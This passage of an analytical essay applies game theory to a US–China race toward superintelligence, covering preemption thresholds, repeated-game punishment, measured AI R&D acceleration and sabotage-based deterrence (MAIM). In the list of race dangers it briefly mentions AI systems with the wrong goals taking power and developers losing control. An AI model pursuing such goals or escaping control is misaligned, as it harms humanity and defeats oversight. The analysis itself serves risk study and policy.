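Suppose that V = 10, D = 100 and q = 20%, as before, that the investment costs 1, and that the follower gets no share. The leader's expected payoff is then 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and the follower's is −20. Both states expect a loss, but the leader's is smaller by 7.

An uncontrolled system harms everyone, whoever built it, so staying behind gives a state no protection. The expected harm from catastrophe, qD, is therefore the same in both payoffs and cancels out when a state compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If D were 1,000 instead of 100, the payoffs would be −193 for leading and −200 for staying behind, and leading would still be better by 7.

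Two thresholds for the size of the prize follow from these payoffs:

- The preemption threshold is the prize at which leading becomes as good as following. It is I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − q)), here 1.25.
- The break-even threshold is the prize at which the leader no longer expects a loss. It is (I + qD) / ((1 − S)(1 − q)), here 26.25.

Tan calls the range between the preemption threshold and the break-even threshold the "suicide region". A prize of 10 lies inside it, so both states race for something that even the winner expects to regret. The region's width is the break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold, or 25. (Tan's notation subtracts them in the opposite order, which would make the width negative.) Doubling D to 200 raises the break-even threshold to 51.25 but leaves the preemption threshold at 1.25, which doubles the width.

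The race also deprives both states of the time they need to make the system safe. In Tan's model, the risk of catastrophe falls as safety research continues, quickly at first and then more slowly. If a certain period of research cuts the risk to 20%, doubling that period cuts it to 4%, and the leader can then expect to gain 4.6 instead of losing 13. But a state that expects its rival to go first can't wait that long. If the prize stays at 10, leading becomes better than following as soon as the chance of a safe system passes 10%, when a catastrophe is still almost 90% likely.

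### If nobody builds

Papenhausen's model gave a Stag Hunt for the same values of V, D and q. This is compatible with Tan's result because Tan compares only leading with following, which assumes that somebody will build. Papenhausen also compares building with an outcome in which nobody builds and nothing changes.

It is easy to add this outcome to Tan's game. Suppose that it is worth 0 to each state, and that if both build, each has an even chance of becoming the leader. The four payoffs are then:

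- R, when both pause: 0
- T, for building while the rival pauses: −13
- P, when both build: −16.5
- S, for pausing while the rival builds: −20

These payoffs are ranked as in a Stag Hunt. If its rival builds, a state does better to build as well, which is Tan's result. If its rival has paused, the state would lose 13 by building, so it pauses too. More generally, mutual building is an equilibrium if the prize is above the preemption threshold, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium if the prize is below the break-even threshold. The suicide region is the range of prizes for which both equilibria exist.

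A larger D enlarges the region by moving only its upper boundary, so it is misleading to treat this growth as bad news. With a prize of 40, a state facing a paused rival would gain 11 by building if D is 100, but would lose 9 if D is 200. The greater danger makes mutual restraint an equilibrium where it was not one before, although racing remains an equilibrium too. It also lowers the trust that restraint requires. With a prize of 10 and a D of 100, a state must be 21% confident that its rival will pause, but if D is 200, it needs to be only 10% confident.

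This weakens one of Tan's predictions. Some people hope that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would bring governments to cooperate. Tan expects it to have little effect, because a higher estimate of D cancels out. That is correct if a government is certain its rival will build. But an unsure government would need less confidence that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, and it would know that its rival had seen the disaster too.

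Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The formula for the standoff has the same form as the break-even threshold. The two situations differ in what a state expects to happen if it waits. A state that waits also survives if its rival has paused its AI programme.

The cancellation effect also depends on the assumption that a state's own choice doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses lets safety research catch up, which lowers that probability, so the harm from a disaster doesn't cancel out.

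### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They start from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. The numbers only rank the outcomes. They then change the payoffs one at a time.

First they lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because they think advocates of racing underestimate the dangers. They list five:

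- AI systems with the wrong goals could take power.
- A person or group could use an obedient system to dominate everybody else.
- Fear of a rival's system could lead to a preventive war.
- A series of disruptions could weaken society until it collapses.
- People could gradually hand control to AI systems because their competitors were doing so.

Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first danger. The others require laws, institutions and political agreements, which take time. A race also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research is meant to detect dangerous systems, which achieves little if the developer can't stop without falling behind. And if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

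Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first state to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. Finally, arguing that cooperation, and possibly deterrence, would reduce the dangers further, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which produces a Stag Hunt.

The last change is the weakest part of the argument. Before it, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not, and a state whose rival races does better to race, so racing never leaves a state worse off. Raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 makes it better to hold back when the rival does, but only by assuming that cooperation will work, which is much of what sceptics deny. Lowering the payoff for racing alone would reach the same conclusion more directly. A system with the wrong goals is dangerous even if only one state is racing, yet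 the tables subtract nothing for this danger from that payoff. Subtracting 1 there as well would reduce it to 2, below the 3 for mutual restraint, without assuming anything about the benefits of cooperation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, which is the case Tan models. They consider that certainty unrealistic and believe that a state's decision to race makes its rival much more likely to race too. In their view, the great powers were not yet racing in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. Tan sees the same period as a race that was accelerating despite experts' warnings. Rapid progress by companies is compatible with both views and is weak evidence of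 whether governments would refuse to stop. The more recent verdict on China by Rendall and colleagues is not independent support for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are two of that paper's three authors.

### The state that thinks itself safer

The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of a state's decision to race only if the risk is the same whichever state leads. Tan also considers a state that believes it is more careful than its rival. According to Tan, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work by claiming that AI would be safer in their hands than in somebody else's.

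Suppose a state puts the risk at 20% if it leads and 30% if its rival does. Its payoff for leading is still −13, but its payoff for following falls from −20 to −30, so the advantage of leading rises from 7 to 17. Tan calls the additional 10 the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two risks, so a worse catastrophe gives such a state more reason to lead. If D were 200, the premium would be 20. With D at 100, a state that believed the risk was more than one percentage point lower if it led would rather lead than follow even without a prize, because the reduction in risk would be worth more than the investment.

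Both governments can believe this about themselves, although at most one is right. Each may then see its own racing as a safety measure and its rival's as a threat.

However, like the cancellation effect, the saviour premium matters only if the rival builds. The more careful state still loses 13 by building while its rival is paused. Its belief means it must be 40% confident, rather than 21%, that its rival will pause before it will pause itself. If D then doubles, the required confidence falls to 29%, because the loss from building alone grows by more than the premium.

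A state in this position can also reduce the danger by making its rival's AI safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of AI, so each has a reason to publish solutions to that problem. As a precedent, they cite the United States' decision during the Cold War to give the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If such help lowered the rival's risk from 30% to 20%, the premium would disappear. But a government may not want to help a rival build a system that it expects the rival to use against it.

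### Deposits and shared prizes

Tan doubts that voluntary agreements to pause would work, because they leave the payoffs as they are, and proposes two ways to change them. One is private liability. A developer would deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying a system, and would lose the money if it deployed without a safety certificate. Only the leader would bear this cost, so it would not cancel out between rivals.

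Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice D, or 200 in the example, so that the leader takes the harm to both states into account, as a planner acting for both would. Tan concedes that no company or government could afford this if D stood for the destruction of civilisation, so the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive. For a prize of 10, a smaller deposit would make following as good as leading. In Tan's formula, the leader loses the deposit only if the system goes wrong, so it must be 35. In Tan's description of the scheme, the leader loses the deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate, so 7 is enough.

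Washington and Beijing could each demand deposits from their own companies, but Tan's scheme relies on a regulator, and no regulator has authority over the two governments. Each would have to agree to put money out of its own reach if the other did the same, and to accept somebody else's judgement of what was safe. That would be an arms control treaty with a financial penalty, and each side would need much the same assurance as it would for a pause. Even then, the penalty might not hold, because a state that could dominate all others could presumably recover its deposit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a possible starting point for enforcement, but they found few concrete proposals that would be strong enough.

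The other remedy is to share the prize. Tan refers to a "windfall clause", a commitment by the winner to distribute part of its gains. If the follower receives half, leading has no advantage and still lowers the leader's payoff by 1. In the example, a share of about 44% makes leading and following equally good for a prize of 10, and a share of about 49% eliminates the suicide region. But under a windfall clause, the rival has to rely on a promise that nobody could make the winner keep. Sharing would be more dependable if the winner were unable to take everything.

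### Does the winner take all?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the argument that sufficiently advanced AI would produce new weapons and other technologies, and that past a certain point the leader could maintain or increase its advantage indefinitely. Aschenbrenner's belief that a few months' lead could be decisive depends on AI improving itself rapidly. Those months could then separate a system at roughly human level from one far above it, and he expects the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons.

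Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive strategic advantage may depend on the size of the lead, not on reaching a particular level first. A state whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They give several reasons why a large lead may be hard to get or keep. Each advance at the frontier may be more expensive than the last, while followers can learn from the leader's models. A rival state's spies could also steal a model. On a common five-level scale of security, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three, far too low to stop a determined state. A state must also build new AI into large numbers of weapons before it can win wars with it, and progress in robotics has been slow. A rival about to fall hopelessly behind could resort to sabotage.

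Aschenbrenner's argument depends on rapid self-improvement, but they also argue that the faster AI improves, the greater the risk that its developers lose control of it, in which case no state has the advantage. A safe and decisive victory may still be possible, but the conditions most favourable to a large lead are also among the most dangerous. They accept that none of their objections is conclusive, since AI might, for instance, greatly improve companies' security or find more efficient ways to train its successors.

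Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that even a large technological lead would bring political control. In a March 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they pointed out that strong states can impose only so much on nuclear-armed ones. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength. Yet the United States has little power to make Russia or North Korea give way on what matters most to them. It also lost to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and it did not use its early nuclear monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union.

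These cases are good evidence that wealth and better weapons don't guarantee obedience. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Russia and North Korea can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, while it is unclear whether China could against a rival with superintelligence. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could threaten a country's ability to retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this ability would be very hard to remove, except in a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months and rivals might have no time to adapt. Even then, they expect armed forces and governments to need much longer than a few months to test and adopt what the AI had made possible.

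The writer Dan Wang rejects the idea that the AI race has a finish line. In a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute in January 2026, he argues that success will depend on electricity, manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use AI, as well as on good models. If he is right, the country that is second to build the most advanced system could still come out ahead.

In Tan's model, all these objections mean that the follower gets a larger share. The table below shows the effect of changing that share while keeping the other numbers the same. The last column shows how confident a state must be that its rival will pause in order to prefer pausing too.

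| Follower's share | Preemption threshold | Break-even threshold | Gain from leading rather than following | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 26.25 | 7 | 21% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 35 | 3 | 9% |
| 40% | 6.25 | 43.75 | 0.6 | 2% |
| 45% | 12.5 | 47.7 | −0.2 | none |

This matters even if a government thinks the winner might take everything. If it sees a 30% chance of that and a 70% chance that the two states end up with equal shares, the follower's expected share is 35%. Leading is then better than following by a factor of only 1.4, and the government needs to be just 4% confident that its rival will pause to justify pausing itself.

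That figure is so low partly because the follower in Tan's model loses only the prize. Tan's commentary for the Lowy Institute describes defeat as the loss of sovereignty, which many governments would consider far worse. If domination by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, at −100, a state certain that the winner takes all should pause only if it is at least 77% confident that its rival will too. If the state sees a 30% chance that the winner takes all, the threshold is 45%.

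## Whether repeated dealings sustain restraint as AI progress accelerates

In most of the models so far, each government chooses once. In reality, Washington and Beijing can watch each other and choose repeatedly until somebody builds a superintelligence. A state that would gain by breaking a pause may keep it for fear of what its rival would do next. This can make restraint rational even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but only if the rival can discover the cheating and respond before the cheater has won.

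### Why rivals who meet again can cooperate

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the argument famous with two computer tournaments, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Entrants submitted programs that played many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both times. Oye applied the idea to states, which usually expect to keep dealing with each other.

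The folk theorem in game theory implies that players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by threatening to punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues point out that this fails if both players know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both cheat in it. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Even without a known end, both players building in every round is still an equilibrium, so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

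The harshest threat available is grim trigger, a strategy in which each state pauses until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then builds forever. A state can always get at least P by building, so no threat within the game can push it below P. If grim trigger can't deter cheating, milder punishments can't either.

Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a state gives to a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. At 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round counts as 9. A state that keeps the pause gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats and its rival takes k rounds to respond, it gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that. This is worth ((1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P)/(1 − δ). Keeping the pause is at least as good if:

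δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The right-hand side is a cheat's gain per round before discovery, divided by the drop in its payoff when punishment starts. With payoffs of 5 for T, 3 for R and 1 for P, this ratio is 2/4, or 0.50. The discount factor must then be at least 0.50 if the rival responds after one round, 0.79 if it responds after three and 0.89 if it responds after six.

Repetition doesn't help with a government that sees no danger in the race. If states receive Papenhausen's payoffs in every round, with V at 10 and D at 100, the right-hand side is 0.47 at a 5% risk of catastrophe and 0.90 at 1%. At zero risk, a mutual race is no worse than a mutual pause, so it is no punishment. The right-hand side is then 1, which no state that discounts the future can satisfy. Above Papenhausen's threshold of about 9%, a state has no temptation to cheat and needs no threat. Punishment therefore matters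 only to governments that fear the race somewhat, but not enough to stop on their own.

### The RAND models

An AI race also differs from Axelrod's tournaments because one success could end it. Abraham and colleagues model such a race, in which two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development of AGI, and exactly one of them will develop it. Restraint in this model therefore means developing AGI carefully rather than stopping.

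In the version with a single choice, the country that comes first gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance x of coming first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a Stag Hunt if c is the larger. The left-hand side is the expected gain from improving one's chance of coming first. With invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.25 for x, it comes to 2. At a cost of 1, a country gets 7 by accelerating alone and 6 if both are careful, so it accelerates. At a cost of 3, it gets 5 by accelerating alone and prefers to be careful if its rival is.

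In Abraham and colleagues' game, no level of harm from acceleration is high enough to make a country hold back alone. A country suffers the harm, c, as soon as its rival accelerates, even if it then comes first with its own careful system. Since it suffers c whether or not it accelerates too, c cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, and accelerating is always the better reply. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

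They then let the countries choose again and again. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn interim returns from the AI they already have. Each earns C if both are careful and D if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If the countries commit themselves to one course from the start, mutual care is an equilibrium when:

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

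With the values above and a cost of 1, the second bracket equals 1. At a 10% chance of AGI per round, careful development must yield at least 0.11 more than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance, it must yield at least 1 more, so the interim benefits of restraint have to grow as AGI gets closer.

Accelerating alone may well be more profitable, since better models attract customers. If, for illustration, C is 1, F is 1.5 and D is 0.5, mutual care is never an equilibrium at a cost of 1 without a threat of punishment. Abraham and colleagues also examine grim trigger, under which both countries accelerate forever after any breach. With these numbers, grim trigger sustains restraint as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below 50%.

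Their version of grim trigger assumes that the other country responds in the very next round. If the response takes k rounds instead, the condition in this example becomes p^k > 0.5. This is essentially the earlier condition with p, the chance that the race continues for another round, in place of the discount factor, because p determines how much future rounds count. The chance of AGI in each round must then stay below about 21% if the response takes three rounds, and below about 11% if it takes six.

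If p is large enough, the threat works whenever C exceeds D, meaning that both countries earn more in the meantime by developing AI carefully than by racing. Abraham and colleagues give no figures for these returns. They also keep p the same whether or not either country accelerates. But if careful development delays AGI, restraint has more time to work, and racing weakens the threat of punishment by bringing the end of the game closer.

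Root, also at RAND, reaches a bleaker result. The two countries in his opening game sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, and repeating the game worsens the competition. In his account, accumulating risks could eventually make them cooperate on preventing proliferation. These risks include misuse, proliferation itself and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

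The folk theorem doesn't contradict Root, since it shows only that cooperation is possible when the same game recurs. In an arms race the game changes, because a state that loses ground to sabotage in one round begins the next weaker. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on arms races, criticises repeated-game models, including Axelrod's, for leaving out stocks of arms or knowledge that persist from one period to the next. Those stocks matter a great deal in AI because a developer can use today's model to help build its successor.

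### What acceleration does to the threat of punishment

Suppose a state needs six months to discover a secret project and respond to it, and a round is the amount of progress that used to take two months. The delay is then three rounds. If progress doubles in speed, the same six months contain six rounds, and the discount factor required to sustain the pause rises from 0.79 to 0.89. A state with a discount factor of 0.85 would have kept the pause before the acceleration but would break it afterwards.

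This holds only if the state discounts by rounds of progress instead of by calendar time. A leader who is simply impatient cares less about next year than about this one, however much AI improves in between. Shorter rounds bring such a leader's discount factor per round closer to 1, which exactly offsets the greater number of rounds. Acceleration weakens the threat of punishment when progress itself may end the game, as in Abraham and colleagues' model. If each step forward carries the same chance of reaching AGI, taking the steps faster leaves fewer months to punish a cheat.

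Later rounds are also likely to have larger stakes, but this needn't make restraint harder, because the future benefits a state would lose by cheating grow too. If every payoff grows by 5% a round, a discount factor of 0.85 has the effect of 0.89, just enough for a six-round delay. Restraint becomes harder when the temptation to cheat grows faster than the other payoffs. If T rises from 5 to 9 while R and P remain at 3 and 1, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The discount factor must then be at least 0.91 for a three-round delay and 0.95 for a six-round one. AI that speeds up AI research could have this effect, because a secret head start would compound. A state could also keep an agreement while the stakes were low and break it when it would gain the most from cheating.

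Breakout is a more direct threat, because a cheat with a decisive lead no longer has to fear punishment. Let h be the chance that a cheat gains such a lead in any one round before its rival responds, and suppose that it then receives T for ever. The condition becomes:

(δ(1 − h))^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a 10% chance of breakout per round has these effects:

| Rounds before the rival responds | Discount factor needed, no breakout | Discount factor needed, 10% chance of breakout per round |
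|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.91 | none is high enough |

In the example with a six-month delay, doubling the speed of progress moves the two states from the second row to the third, where restraint is rational only for a state that cares almost as much about the distant future as about today. With one more round of delay, restraint is not rational even for a perfectly patient state.

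These figures are biased toward restraint because they value a decisive lead no more highly than ordinary successful cheating. If the lead were worth 20 a round instead of 5, even a perfectly patient state would cheat once its total chance of breakout passed about 11%. If the chance of breakout were 10% per round, the rival would have to respond after a single round to deter cheating.

Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout would be "too easy" implies a high h. A state can lower h by staying close enough behind to catch up quickly, or by making its armed forces and infrastructure harder to overwhelm. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience helps even if the rival is untrustworthy, because it makes a short lead less likely to be decisive.

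### How fast progress is accelerating

Much of the best evidence of acceleration comes from one company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They thought the company's use of AI in research probably caused most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting people rather than working alone.

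METR's main published measure, an index of benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, though it was unsure of this. It also warned that the index favours tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further.

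Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. Two governments trying to monitor a pause would have the same problem, because the data that best showed how fast a project was moving might also help a rival move faster.

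Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold had apparently been crossed. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would report in the coming weeks on where it stood against the policy.

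OpenAI's data concern a narrower ability. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, teaches the model to predict text, and the model's loss measures how badly it does so. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and roughly seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, after February 2026.

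It doesn't follow that AI became useful seven times as fast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says the measure misses advances outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss. OpenAI attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commentator gw suspects that two years of delayed human research and unused computing power produced results all at once. If so, the recent rate may not last. Two broader indices of capability show no such break in trend, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

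Other data also show acceleration, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several growth curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models trained to reason step by step. This makes a doubling at one leading company more plausible.

If METR's range is used in the punishment condition for illustration, an acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times turns a three-round delay into one of about four to nine rounds. The required discount factor is then between 0.84 and 0.93 without breakout, but with a 10% chance of breakout per round it ranges from 0.93 to a level that no state could reach. Whether punishment can work at all could therefore depend on where the true acceleration falls within METR's range.

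All this assumes that progress on well-specified tasks is the kind that matters between states, and it may not be. METR and OpenAI measured software inside American companies, so their figures don't show how fast Chinese developers are moving, how long either government would take to notice a secret project, or how soon an army could use what a laboratory had built. If both countries doubled their pace, a one-year lead would come to represent two years of progress at the old pace, and the gap in capability would widen even though neither side had gained time on the other.

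### Learning and responding in time

Even patient governments that can detect cheating quickly may struggle to sustain restraint if they no longer know the payoffs. Oye argued that repeated dealings support cooperation only if payoffs stay fairly stable over time. He contrasted military budgets, which states can adjust each year in roughly the same circumstances, with a surprise attack, which changes the circumstances of later decisions. An AI race could begin with repeated decisions like those about budgets and end with a move that, like a surprise attack, changes the payoffs from then on.

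A government can learn from earlier dealings with a rival only if they resemble later ones. A rival's record of keeping small promises about weaker systems is little guide to whether it will keep one that prevents it from gaining a decisive lead. The two sides may also disagree about when the stakes rose. One may still regard a large training run as ordinary commercial research while the other sees it as an attempt to gain dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union had both had nuclear weapons for 14 years when they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. If AI progress keeps accelerating, Washington and Beijing might have much less time to reach a comparable agreement.

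AI could speed up monitoring and negotiation as well as research. If it halves the time needed to detect and answer a breach while doubling the pace of progress, the delay remains at three rounds and the threat of punishment is as strong as before. But people will probably still want to make the final decision, and they may be slower. Suppose that in the six-month example, detection takes four months and a government's decision to respond takes two. If AI halves only the detection time, the total falls to four months, which is four rounds at the doubled pace. The required discount factor then rises to 0.84 instead of 0.89, so faster monitoring offsets only about half of the increase.

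OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to allow the full acceleration that may be possible in pretraining. He is writing about overseeing AI models, not foreign governments, but the two problems overlap because a government that used AI to look for cheating would need to trust the AI's findings.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity", part of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that accelerating AGI development could enhance stability. Faster progress might well shorten the period in which each government must guess what the other is about to achieve. In the repeated game, this helps sustain restraint if the governments gain clarity before either can break out, for example because both learn that no lead would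 be decisive. If they learn instead that a lead would be decisive, each has a reason to rush that it didn't have while it was unsure.

Governments could also try to keep the rounds long. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measures, which none of them would cross until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A similar limit between states would give each side more time to detect cheating and reduce what a few months of it could achieve. It would have to take effect early, because once a single round of undetected cheating offers a good chance of a decisive lead, states would be as tempted to break a promise to go slowly as a promise to stop.

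## Whether the threat of sabotage can enforce restraint

In the repeated game, the worst consequence of cheating was that the rival would start building too. A rival could also threaten to stop the cheat's project by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect such threats to keep the great powers from racing to superintelligence, much as the threat of retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from nuclear war. Their critics think the comparison fails, partly because losing an AI project is far less serious than losing a country.

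### Why nuclear retaliation deters

Deterring a state means dissuading it from an action by making the action less worthwhile. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes two ways to do this. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, for instance by arming an ally against invasion. Deterrence by punishment leaves the state worse off even if the action succeeds, for instance through economic sanctions. Either way, the state being deterred must believe that the state making the threat has the means and the will to carry it out.

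Mutual assured destruction is deterrence by punishment, and it can make restraint rational for both sides. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, trace its success to several features of nuclear weapons. Each side can expect to have enough weapons left after a surprise attack to launch a devastating second strike. Each would see the missiles coming and know who had fired them. Each can tolerate the other's arsenal, because nuclear weapons are inert until somebody launches them.

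*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a formula for a nuclear standoff that shows how much the threat of retaliation matters. Let π be the chance that an attacker destroys its enemy's weapons before they can be used, D the attacker's loss from retaliation, and I its loss from the attack itself. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. For illustration, if D is 1,000 and I is 1, the prize must exceed 1,002 when the attacker has an even chance of disarming its enemy, and 9,010 when it has a 10% chance.

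This explains why neither superpower launched an all-out attack, but not how a nuclear power can win a dispute over something less than its survival, since nobody will believe a threat to start a war that would destroy the state making it. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that leaders can raise the risk of war without deciding to start one, which he called a "threat that leaves something to chance". Kluth retells Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to set the room on fire, but each can behave so provocatively that a fire may start by accident.

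Such brinkmanship can be rational. Suppose war would do each state 1,000 units of harm, while giving way in the dispute would do the first state 10 units and the second 5. To avoid giving way, the first should accept a risk of war of up to 1%, and the second only 0.5%. The first can therefore win by raising the risk slightly above 0.5%. If neither knows how much the other has at stake, they may raise it much higher, and two rational governments could end up in a war that neither wanted. The Cold War's near misses show that the risk of war was real.

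### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published their proposal in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They dismiss voluntary reciprocal restraint as implausible and expect states to restrain one another through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument has five steps:

- A state that alone had superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
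- Rivals will see such a project as a threat to their survival whether or not its owner keeps control. If it does, it may dominate them, and if it doesn't, the AI may destroy them too.
- They will therefore act to disable the project before it succeeds, by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, in the last resort, physical attack.
- They are able to do so, because advanced AI depends on large, visible data centres and on a fragile supply of chips.
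- A state that foresees all this will not make the attempt.

Hendrycks and his co-authors regard this as the default but want to make it less dangerous. States would tell one another which projects would provoke them, respond to a violation in small steps before large ones, and place data centres far from cities. They would also not protect their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer stop them. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited their missile defences, which kept each vulnerable to the other.

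*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers threats of sabotage a possible default and suggests that the threat alone might lead states to police themselves. It adds that for the arrangement to be stable, each side would need enough insight into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

Oscar Delaney's analysis for IAPS puts rough probabilities on the argument for a scenario in which the United States leads. He sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay the American project by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three steps hold is therefore about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they show that an argument can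 probably fail even if each of its steps is more likely than not to hold.

MAIM's name resembles mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Mazarr argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, largely accept this description. They say that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, so it needs neither a second strike nor a way to identify the attacker. A state may hold back because it expects somebody to ruin its project, even if it could never prove who did it. This is a fair answer to critics who fault MAIM for lacking these features. But because MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is little evidence that MAIM would work.

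### How strong the threat must be

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on what a failed bid for superintelligence costs. A state gains V if its bid succeeds, loses L if its rival stops it, and gets 0 if it holds back. If m is the chance that the rival stops the bid, bidding is worth (1 − m)V − mL. The threat deters the state if:

m ≥ V/(V + L)

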